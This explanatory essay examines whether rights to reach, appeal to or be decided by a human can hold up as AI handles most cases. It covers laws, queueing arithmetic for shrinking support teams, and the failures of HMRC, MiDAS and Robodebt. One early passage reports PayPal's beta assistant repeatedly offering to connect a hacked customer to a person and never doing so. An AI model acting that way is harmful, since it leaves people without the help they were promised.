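# Can a right to a human alternative survive when AI handles nearly every case?

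## What a human fallback channel is and what it must do

A human fallback channel is any route by which a person can have a human, instead of an automated system, answer, decide or review. It may be a telephone line, a form that sends a decision back for a second look, or a box to tick before any decision is made. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the idea to a French data-processing law of 1978. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others have since endorsed some version of it. Humans handled nearly every case in 1978, and it is less clear whether an organisation can keep its promise of a human alternative once AI handles nearly every case and few staff remain.

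Elliott Advocacy's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes how Amy Pollick needed such a channel in 2026, after hackers emptied her PayPal account. PayPal's assistant, a generative AI system still in beta testing, replied that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She accepted four times, but the assistant kept repeating the same offer word for word. She wrote to the company's executive office and got no reply. After she had spent two weeks trying to recover $125, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott reached a PayPal employee. The company then phoned her, apologised and returned the money.

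The case was simple. The assistant could not handle the request, so its first reply was correct. PayPal had staff who could refund the money, and they did so once they knew about the case, but Pollick had no way to reach them through the assistant.

### Three promises

Pollick wanted to reach a person, which is the simplest thing a law can guarantee. In August 2024 the White House announced that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The bureau never wrote it. Such a rule would cover only contact, without specifying what the person who answers must be able to do.

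A promise of human review applies after a machine has decided something. Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, will let consumers request human review when an algorithm makes a consequential decision against them. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has given Europeans a similar right since 2018. Such laws cover areas such as credit, housing, jobs and insurance. Elliott Advocacy points out that they don't cover getting hacked, so a right to review would not have helped Pollick.

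An opt-out is a right to refuse automated handling in advance and deal with a human from the start. From 2027, California's new privacy rules will require businesses to offer one for significant decisions, unless they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The two options make very different demands on staff, because opt-outs require a human to handle each case in full, including those the machine would have approved, while appeals involve only people who were refused and then appealed.

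*The right to human decision* also lists a stronger form, which bars machines from certain decisions altogether. The EU's Platform Work Directive does this for gig workers by requiring a human being to take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) reprints the clause. Workers don't have to request a human decision, but the company needs enough people to decide every case.

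### Reach, authority and capacity

A human fallback channel promised on paper must pass three tests to work in practice: reach, authority and capacity. It has reach if a person can get to a human soon enough for it to help. It has authority if that human has the information, time and power to change the outcome. It has capacity if there are enough skilled staff to keep it operating.

A human fallback channel can be easy to reach but lack the authority to help. Suppose a bank's agents answer the phone within a minute, but the customer's record shows them only the words "account restricted", which the customer has already seen in the app. Only the fraud team can lift the restriction, and agents cannot contact that team. A tenant-screening firm might have the opposite problem. Suppose its analyst reads whole files carefully and often overturns refusals, but takes requests only by post and answers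 in six weeks, by which time someone else has rented the flat.

Capacity failures take longer to show. Suppose a council keeps two experienced caseworkers to correct its benefits software, and they clear each day's disputes by evening. One is about to retire, nobody else in the office has assessed a claim by hand, and the council plans to extend the software to housing claims. Claimants get prompt and competent help now, but the channel will not last the year.

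The capacity a fallback channel needs depends on its workload, which is the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by handling time, the average staff time per case in hours. Thirty calls an hour at twelve minutes each make a workload of six, which keeps six people busy on average.

The reviewer's authority has attracted the most legal attention, because many rules apply only to solely automated decisions, in which no human plays a meaningful part. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) quotes the current UK test, which is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation could try to escape such a rule by having an employee click "approve". Under EU guidance that Adams-Prassl reprints, that would not count as meaningful, because the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

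Its opposite is rubber-stamp review, in which a human formally approves the machine's output without examining the case. Reviewers can do this in good faith. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) relays a warning that reviewers often lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case, and it describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice. People can also follow a script as rigidly as a program does. One of Elliott's readers, Nancy, tried to correct the date of a doctor's appointment, but the staff member repeated the same stock phrase each time. She accepted the wrong date and remarked that a bot would have served her about as well.

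One way to check whether reviewers have authority is to measure the reversal rate, the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that change. The rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a rate of 2% might mean that the original decisions were good or that nobody examined them.

### A stopped benefit

A British case involves all three tests. Between August and October 2025, HMRC, the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. Michael Boylan told The Detail, in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, that he had flown from London to France for Easter with his wife and daughter and come home by ferry. The records covered only flights. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, according to the National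 Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that staff took each decision to suspend. Human involvement did not protect the claimants, however. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had first searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. Those staff were not available in time for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The shortage of skilled people (capacity) left the human step unable to catch the errors it should have caught (authority).

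HMRC handled 132 calls in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. Many claimants had received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC got through the backlog by giving its staff more power to settle cases. A dedicated phone team could confirm eligibility during the call, without further documents, and newly trained staff ran a simplified payroll check that restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. By then HMRC had closed 76% of the cases it eventually found eligible. But the National Audit Office thinks phone confirmation probably lowered the standard of evidence, so the 59% may include some people who should not have been receiving the money.

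This case involved no AI, only a comparison of two sets of records. The older benefits cases in Michigan and Australia were similar, with simple rule-based software producing fraud and debt notices. We can't infer much from their error rates about what a current AI model would get wrong. They are still relevant because a person who received an official notice and knew it was mistaken had to find somebody able to reopen the case, and better software makes that situation less common but doesn't make it easier to resolve.

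### Why people want a human

The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human agent. Half also found that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, so the demand for a human option does not simply reflect hostility to the technology.

The most practical reason comes from Boylan's ferry crossing, where the data lacked the fact that mattered. In related cases, the data are right but the usual inference from them is wrong. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to rate human and automated decisions in one of four settings. In hiring, 76% found human decisions acceptable and 44% automated ones. For mortgages the figures were 73% and 46%, and for prison sentencing 46% and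 33%. For health insurance there was no real difference. One participant pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may lack a long credit history. Another said that a human can override a strict reading of the data, which is a form of discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule when it fits the case badly. Participants also worried that nobody would answer for a machine's mistakes, or be able to explain them well enough for an appeal.

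Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people want human review only to correct errors, in which case demand for it should fall as systems improve. Each of 1,919 US job seekers made eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features: who makes the final decision, how many qualified applicants are wrongly rejected, and whether applicants can appeal to a human or opt out. Putting a human in charge of the final decision raised the chance that a participant chose a system by 27 percentage points on average. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by about 28 points, offering an appeal by 16, and offering an opt-out by 13.

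Participants valued an appeal almost the same in a system that wrongly rejected 30% of good applicants as in one that wrongly rejected 10%. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in the system that made more mistakes. The result fits the idea that people also want an appeal as a sign that they matter enough to get a hearing. It does not prove it, since participants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the imaginary appeals involved no waiting time, which a thinly staffed channel would add.

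### The case for the machine

Humans are slow, and they are not reliably fair. Participants in Bosri and colleagues' study said that racial bias, pressure to meet quotas, and an employee's mood on the day can make human decisions unfair. Several valued automated systems for processing many applications quickly and consistently. Elliott, who wants a federal right to reach a person, concedes that a machine resets a password or finds a refund faster than any human could.

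In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq turned such doubts into a general argument. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, he found every possible justification for the right wanting and proposed a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. AI has improved enormously since 2020, which strengthens his argument wherever accuracy is what matters. Adding a human can even make results worse. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites evidence that people often misjudge when to override an algorithm, even when they have information the algorithm lacks.

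The Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl goes further, concluding in the abstract of *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) that the right has failed on every one of its aims, from accuracy to dignity. The alternative is to involve people through a say in the system's design before it runs, regular reviews of its overall effects, and challenges to individual decisions afterwards. Somebody still has to hear those challenges, so even a sceptic about the right needs a channel that passes the same three tests.

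Better data can deal with a problem like Boylan's in the child benefit case, and HMRC added ferry and Channel Tunnel records before it restarted the scheme. But HMRC realised it had to act when the calls mounted in mid-October. People who answer the phone find out where a system is going wrong, often before its managers do. An AI answering the calls could collect the same complaints, but somebody would still have to read them and have the power to stop the suspensions.

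### How much AI handles in late 2026

Customer service has gone furthest in using AI to handle cases. Tom Eggemeier, chief executive of the customer-service software company Zendesk, told Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%*, that AI agents resolve 80% to 90% of support interactions at the company's most advanced customers, and the rest go to humans. These are a vendor's figures for its most advanced customers, so the average will be lower.

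The definition of a resolved case also matters. A containment rate is the share of contacts that the automated system closes without passing them to a human, whether or not the problem was solved. Pollick's four attempts would have raised PayPal's containment rate. Zendesk uses a stricter measure for billing. The conversation must stay closed for 72 hours, and a second AI check must confirm that the system dealt with the issue. Zendesk charges nothing under this scheme when the AI hands a customer to a human. This keeps the company from billing for failures, but Zendesk also earns more when fewer people reach a human.

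Public administration is harder to measure. *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)* (Neely, 2026) describes WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Since January 2026, the pilot has used AI alongside human reviewers to review treatments for approval in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is suing the agency in charge for records of how the model operates.

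In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of customer service leaders had made AI-driven layoffs among frontline staff or planned them by early 2027. The remaining staff won't necessarily have less work when AI handles a larger share of contacts, because the total number of contacts may grow. Eggemeier had contacted companies about ten times in the previous week, more than in the whole year before, because instant service makes asking easy. If a company's contacts double from 1,000 to 2,000 a day while the share going to humans halves from 20% to 10%, its staff still handle 200 a day, and those are harder because the AI has already handled the easy ones.

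## How waiting times behave when the human team shrinks

A phone team needs more staff than its average workload requires. Calls that keep 100 people busy on average will need 110 at some moments and 90 at others, and staff can't save idle time in quiet spells for busy ones. How long callers wait therefore depends on how many spare staff the team has. A small team needs proportionally far more spare staff than a large one, which matters for fallback channels because AI turns large teams into small ones.

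### The Erlang C model

Erlang C is the usual formula for estimating waits. Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, derives it from three inputs: the number of calls arriving per hour, the average handling time and the number of staff. The first two give the workload. An imaginary support line receives 1,000 calls an hour before it adopts AI, at six minutes each. Its workload is 100, meaning 100 hours of work arrive every hour, and it has 110 staff.

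The first step is to check that the staff can finish calls faster than they arrive. If they can't, the queue keeps growing.

The second step gives the chance that a caller has to wait, which is the chance of finding everybody busy. With *a* for the workload and *n* for the number of staff:

chance of waiting = T / (S + T)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … + a^(n−1)/(n−1)!

T = (a^n / n!) × n/(n − a)

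The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. Each term in S is the relative likelihood that a particular number of staff are busy, from none up to all but one. T is the relative likelihood that all staff are busy, with or without a queue. For two staff and a workload of one, S is 2 and T is 1, so one caller in three waits. For the support line, the chance of waiting is 24%.

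The third step turns this chance into an average wait:

average wait = chance of waiting × handling time / (n − a)

The last part, handling time divided by the number of spare staff, is the average wait for callers who have to wait. Here it is six minutes divided by ten, or 36 seconds. Since only 24% of callers wait, the average over all callers is about 8.5 seconds.

The choice of 110 staff follows a common guideline, the square-root staffing rule. If staff were unlimited, the number of busy people would vary around the workload with a standard deviation equal to its square root. The rule sets the number of spare staff in proportion to that variation:

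n = a + β√a

The manager chooses β, and a higher value means shorter waits. With β at 1, a workload of 100 requires 10 spare people. In *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017), van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart compare the square-root rule with two simpler ones as a system grows. If the number of spare staff stays fixed, most callers end up waiting. If it grows in proportion to the workload, almost nobody waits but many staff sit idle. Under the square-root rule, a large team can answer quickly while staying busy nearly all the time. The team gradually loses this advantage as it shrinks.

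### The same line after AI

Suppose AI now closes 95% of the calls. The 50 an hour it could not finish take 15 minutes each on average. The workload is 12.5, and the square-root rule with the same β gives 16 staff.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour reaching staff | 1,000 | 50 |
| Handling time | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Workload | 100 | 12.5 |
| Staff | 110 | 16 |
| Chance of waiting | 24% | 26% |
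| Average wait | 8.5 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Average wait with three people absent | 20 seconds | 25 minutes |

The chance of waiting has hardly changed, but the average wait has risen from 8.5 seconds to 68. It is eight times as long because each call takes two and a half times as long to finish, and the team has only 3.5 more people than its workload requires, down from 10. A wait of 68 seconds is still good service. Getting back to 8.5 seconds would take 19 people, about 50% more than the workload requires, whereas the old team needed only 10% more.

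Calls to staff have fallen by 95%, but the workload has fallen by only 87.5%. A manager who cuts staff in line with calls would keep six of the 110. Six people can finish 24 calls an hour while 50 arrive, so an eight-hour day would end with 208 people still in the queue, more than the team could clear the next day even if nobody else rang. A more careful manager might keep the old margin of 10% above workload, which requires 14 people. That team can keep up with the calls, but callers wait nearly six minutes on average.

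Absences lengthen waits far more in a small team than in a large one. Having three people off sick adds 12 seconds to the large team's wait. In the team of 16, the first absence raises the average wait from 68 seconds to about two and a half minutes, the second to six minutes and the third to 25 minutes. Each absence removes a larger share of the remaining spare capacity, and a team of 13 has only half a person's worth left.

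Waiting times also depend on how well the AI works. If it closes 90% of calls instead of 95%, staff receive 100 calls an hour instead of 50, and their workload doubles to 25. Sixteen people can't keep up with that, and the line would need about 30. The extra calls may be easier than the rest, but even if they took only the old six minutes each, the workload would be 17.5, still too much for 16 people. The old team of 110 could have taken 50 extra six-minute calls an hour with an average wait of 38 seconds. A surge can also come from callers, for instance when AI makes appeals easier to write.

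### What happens when callers hang up

Erlang C assumes that nobody hangs up, which is plainly untrue when the wait is 25 minutes. *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, by Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison, compared the formula with a simulation that relaxed many of its assumptions and found significant errors. TechTarget's *Erlang C* says the formula overstates the problem when service is poor, because every caller who gives up shortens the queue for the others.

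*Evaluating the Erlang C and Erlang A Models for Call Center Modeling*, by Robbins and co-authors, explains a related model, Erlang A, which accounts for callers who hang up. If callers will wait 15 minutes on average before giving up, the 13-person team has an average wait of about 85 seconds instead of 25 minutes, and 9% of callers hang up, compared with 3% when all 16 people are at work. With six staff, 52% hang up. The 25-minute figure is therefore better read as a sign that the team has almost no slack than as a forecast. A queue so close to full load would also take days to reach its long-run average, so waits on a single bad morning would be shorter.

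A caller who hangs up has not reached a human. An organisation that reports only its average wait could lose a tenth of its callers, or half of them, without the average looking alarming. To find out whether callers can reach a human, it would have to count those who gave up and check how many of them called again.

Other assumptions make the formula too optimistic. It assumes that staff are interchangeable and that people call independently, at random around a steady average. But calls are no longer independent when an automated system makes the same mistake about thousands of people at once, as it can. HMRC's child benefit letters caused this kind of surge, which was far larger than any staffing margin based on the square root of the usual workload could absorb.

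### How much harder the remaining cases are

The example assumes that the remaining calls are harder and take 15 minutes each. If they still took six minutes, the workload would be 5, and eight people could answer them with an average wait of 20 seconds, which is half the team needed for the longer calls.

AI leaves staff with the harder cases, and it can also make a case worse by trying and failing first. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, measured this in a field experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard chats, and they took over when problems arose. The researchers matched these chats with similar ones that humans handled from the start.

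When software passed a chat to a worker because the problem was beyond the AI, the chat lasted 19% longer than a matched chat, and customers were about as satisfied. When the software passed it on because the customer was frustrated, the chat lasted 41% longer. Ratings in those chats fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week rose by six percentage points. The workers also tried less hard, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Chats that workers chose to take over, usually earlier, lasted only 9.5% longer. These durations include the AI's part of the chat, so they don't measure staff time directly, and today's AI fails less often than a system from 2024. Still, the results suggest that an organisation can shorten its human queue by handing people over before they are angry, even though the AI then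 handles fewer chats on its own.

### Chatbots as gatekeepers

A chatbot that screens callers can also improve the human service behind it. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a company whose chatbot and front-line agents each try to solve a problem before passing it to a more expensive expert. In one scenario without a chatbot, the most profitable plan is to employ three agents who hand the caller over as soon as their first attempt fails, without explaining the problem to the expert. Once a chatbot resolves about 30% of requests, the most profitable plan is to employ two agents who stay with each caller until the problem is solved. Profit per period rises from 1.70 to 2.82 in the model's units. The company uses some of the saved time to give each caller more attention, because better service attracts customers.

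The Alibaba experiment found a small effect of this kind. Workers who supervised the AI still handled other chats alone. Customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher than the control group's, and the workers switched away from them less often. But Alibaba had not cut its staff for the experiment, and fewer than one chat in ten was suitable for the AI.

The result changes when the chatbot is much more capable. In the scenarios where training is cheapest, the chatbot resolves 83% to 90% of requests, and the company keeps two front-line agents if wages are low and none, leaving only the experts, if wages are medium or high. Dada and colleagues thought most chatbots in use at the time were less capable than this, but Zendesk now reports comparable performance for its most advanced customers. The quality gain also depends on the company winning customers through good service, so a tax office,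 which doesn't compete for customers, has no reason to follow the same plan. In these scenarios, a caller who finds the agent busy leaves or tries the chatbot, so no queue can form.

*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) treats the chatbot's effort as a way to control how many cases reach a human. Using more computing power per request costs more but sends fewer people to the queue. Staff can keep up only if they have enough time for the cases that remain when the chatbot does its best. The overall containment rate, which is the share of cases closed without a human, can therefore mislead because it ignores how much staff time each case needs. Closing ten more password resets an hour, at three minutes each, saves half a person's work. Closing ten more fraud cases an hour, at 30 minutes each, would save five people's work but raise the containment rate by the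 same amount.

### When checking the AI takes longer than doing the work

In many fallback channels, a person reviews a draft decision instead of taking a call. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, ask when AI drafts reduce the load on such a team. They help an overloaded team only if the time to review a draft, plus the time to repair a mistake multiplied by the chance that one gets through, is less than the time the work would take by hand. The AI's drafting speed doesn't affect this comparison.

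Waits can grow even when AI reduces total handling time. In the paper's main example, a case takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of cases come back and need well over two hours of extra work, so the average is 51 minutes. Waiting time depends on how much handling times vary as well as on their average, because one very long case delays everyone behind it. If the team receives 0.6 cases an hour, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 50 minutes by hand and 60 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 cases an hour, waits are shorter with AI, because a team close to its limit gains more from the time saved than it loses from the occasional long case.

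The same model links a shortage of staff (capacity) to the quality of review (authority). Every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the others, so in a busy queue it becomes rational to check only the riskiest. When Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common in one calculation, the level of risk below which reviewers let a draft through unread rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewers in the model skip drafts to do their best for the queue as a whole, not because they are lazy or trust the computer too much, but they still rubber-stamp many cases that deserved a proper look.

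Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, reaches a similar result for doctors on an online platform. A doctor can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes with 90% accuracy, or diagnose independently in ten minutes with 95% accuracy. At 50 patients an hour, the platform needs at least nine doctors to diagnose independently, or at least five to confirm. With these assumed figures, the platform's cheapest plan is to employ five doctors to confirm the AI's diagnoses, although this produces twice as many errors as independent diagnosis. More congestion or higher staffing costs strengthen the case for this plan.

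### Help that comes too late

A wait of a few minutes is harmless for a billing question but not for a payment about to leave an account. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which describes a design for controlling AI agents while they run, compares the average wait for a human with the time in which an action can still be undone at no extra cost. If the wait is longer, the escalation is too slow to count as oversight. In one example, a purchasing agent must hold any order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers within ten minutes.

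Comparing averages is too lenient a test, because many callers wait much longer than the average. Under Erlang C, the 16-person team has an average wait of 68 seconds, but about one caller in 40 waits more than ten minutes. With three people absent, six in ten wait that long. With the old team of 110, almost nobody would have. If a statutory time limit on answering applies to each call, a team can breach it even when its average wait is within the limit.

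When no human can review a case in time, refusing by default is a sensible precaution for a company's purchase order, but it would be a poor one for someone whose benefit a machine has stopped, because the benefit would stay stopped. Restoring the payment until someone has looked at the case would protect that person better. The organisation would then bear the cost of its own delays, including some payments to people who were not entitled to them.

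### Callbacks, pooling and standby staff

Callbacks are the cheapest remedy. Callers leave a number, and staff call them back when the line is quiet. This makes waiting less unpleasant and spreads a morning peak over the afternoon. But callbacks don't reduce the workload, so the six-person team would add 26 names to its list every hour and never clear it. Missed callbacks also take up staff time.

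Organisations with small teams can reduce waits by pooling their staff. Suppose four organisations, each with a 16-person team like the one in the example, share a single queue. The average wait falls from 68 seconds to 2.4, and three absences raise it only to about 7 seconds, because a free person in one organisation can now take a call meant for another. If the organisations instead save money by cutting the combined staff from 64 to 55, the average wait returns to about 69 seconds, and three absences raise it to five minutes.

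Pooling requires staff to be able to handle one another's cases. If unfamiliar rules and records add three minutes to every call, the pooled team of 64 has an average wait of 137 seconds, twice that of the separate teams. Staff would also need the power to change decisions made by another organisation. And pooling relies on the four organisations having surges in workload at different times. If all four bought their AI from the same supplier, one faulty update could double everybody's workload at once.

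Organisations might prefer to lend each other only a few people. *Sharing within limits* (2018) models two providers that do this and turn away callers who find nobody free. In large systems, sharing works like full pooling if the number of people shared is well above the square root of the team's size, and like no pooling if it is well below. For a team of 16, the square root is four, so lending one or two people would probably achieve little, although the result strictly holds only for much larger teams.

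Three cross-trained people from another department who can take calls at short notice would bring the depleted team of 13 back to 16, and its average wait from 25 minutes back to 68 seconds. They need regular practice, though, and a department that has automated its own work may have nobody to lend. Wang, Zhu and their co-authors see a related risk in having some workers handle only the cases the AI fails to resolve. These specialists might step in sooner, but they could lose touch with ordinary cases and become exhausted by dealing with angry customers.

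The last option is to pay an outside contractor to stand by. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) studies a company that sets its own staff by the square-root rule and sends some calls to a contractor according to a threshold. When the company can predict its call volume, waits are short and the contractor takes only a small share. The arrangement is most useful when volume is uncertain, as it is when it depends on how many calls an AI handles without passing them to a person. But the contractor will charge for keeping trained people available. Its staff also need access to callers' records and permission to act on them, which organisations may be reluctant to give outsiders.

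### Paying for idle time

Most of these remedies involve paying for staff who are not always busy. Staff in the old team of 110 were idle 9% of the time. This rises to 22% in the team of 16 and 34% in the team of 19, which restores the original wait. Staff could spend some of that time on letters and other work they can drop when the phone rings.

The extra staff cost little compared with what AI has saved. A line with 19 people still employs 91 fewer than before, and its three extra posts compared with a line of 16 are about 3% of the old payroll. But in an ordinary week those three people reduce the average wait by only a minute, and a manager looking for savings will see a team that is idle a third of the time. Erlang C gives the number of spare staff needed to keep waits short, but it doesn't predict whether managers will keep paying for them through the months when nothing goes wrong.

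## Automated fraud and debt notices in Michigan and Australia

Between 2013 and 2019, benefits agencies in Michigan and Australia used simple software to accuse people of taking money they weren't owed. Both agencies had dropped human checks that used to come before an accusation, and they sent accusations much faster than their staff could handle the replies. Michigan stopped after 22 months and Australia after more than four years. Australia later hired thousands of people to restore its phone service, so its figures also show how far spending can improve a service that has deteriorated.

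### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state paid $47 million for the system to automate claims and replace jobs, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello state UIA is lousy at detecting fraud and answering calls*. The agency laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the time of the launch.

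MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. When the two differed, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Another asked why the claimant had felt entitled to them and offered a short list of answers, such as needing the money. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud.

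Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency often posted it to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and MiDAS reviewed cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. An agency would ordinarily have to prove fraud, meaning a deliberate lie, but under MiDAS the claimant had to disprove it, sometimes years later and without knowing what the mismatch was. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so somebody who had received $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

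Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who kept a part-time job while on benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. Because the figures didn't match, MiDAS issued a fraud finding that no one had reviewed. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end. A clerk with both sets of figures would probably have noticed that the totals matched over each two-week period.

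### What the 93% error rate measures

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). MiDAS had decided the reviewed cases without human involvement. The well-known 93% figure therefore covers fewer than half of the cases MiDAS flagged, and it does not measure the accuracy of ordinary claims decisions.

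In about 28,000 other cases, the computer identified the suspected fraud but staff had some part in the decision. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though still high, and staff may also have received different kinds of case.

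In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. A quarterly total doesn't show which weeks a person worked, so averaging assigns earnings to weeks when the person had none. An employee who accepted the averaged figure made the same mistake as the computer.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2019 a federal appeals court let claimants pursue a case that the system had violated due process, the constitutional right to proper notice and a hearing. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment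 Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages. The state then settled for $20 million, almost nine years after the first false findings.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, the national benefits service. Its debt scheme, known as Robodebt, began with a pilot in April 2015. It lasted until November 2019, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the report of a public inquiry that finished in 2023. The department compared the income people had reported to Centrelink each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no better information, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

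Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and then loses her job. She claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She had no earnings while on the benefit, so she owes nothing.

Averaging spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$900 above the threshold, so her benefit should apparently have been A$450 lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850, even though the tax record and all her reports are correct.

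Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Many other people on benefits move in and out of work, which is often why they claim.

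Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. The automated scheme dropped that step and at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to find the payslips or bank statements themselves, for jobs going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. As in Michigan, the burden of proof moved to the person with the least access to the evidence. If that person failed to reply, the averaged figure became a debt.

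The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered more than A$750 million of these debts from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

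### Trying to get a decision changed

Reaching a person was difficult in both places, and neither agency's phone figures showed how difficult. In Michigan, state auditors examined about 310,000 calls to the agency and found that it couldn't account for 244,725 of them, or 79%. Those callers might have been sent to a recorded service, hung up, or got no answer. The agency blamed an old phone system, which it replaced in September 2019.

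Australia published an average wait for Centrelink callers, and it looked steady at 15 minutes and 9 seconds in 2015–16 and 35 seconds longer the next year, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink wait times grow as callers spend up to an hour* (2018). Both figures met the 16-minute target, but they covered only callers who got into the queue. More than 33 million calls failed in a single year, mostly because of busy signals, according to SBS's *More than 33 million calls to Centrelink go unanswered*. Many would have been repeat attempts by the same people. Blocking calls shortens the average wait, and the department defended the practice as the easiest way to "game the system", a phrase SBS quoted.

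The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's design also steered people away from staff. The first letters left out the compliance team's phone number, and the department told front-line staff to send people who rang or visited back to the online form.

Those who got through often reached somebody who could only repeat the letter. One recipient told a Senate committee that phone staff had wrongly insisted that the recipient's circumstances had changed, and asked, "How do you fight that?" (reprinted in barnoldlaw, *Robodebt*, 2022). The front-line employee had no information beyond the averaged figure and no power to withdraw the debt.

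Some people outside the agencies did have that power. Michigan claimants who appealed usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that appeals upheld the fraud decision in only 8% of cases. The 92% reversal rate is close to the 93% that the later review found among cases the computer had decided alone, so people who never appealed were probably about as likely to be innocent as those who did. An appeal would almost certainly have worked for them, but the auditor found that one reason they didn't file one was that the agency's notices were too inadequate for people to appeal in time.

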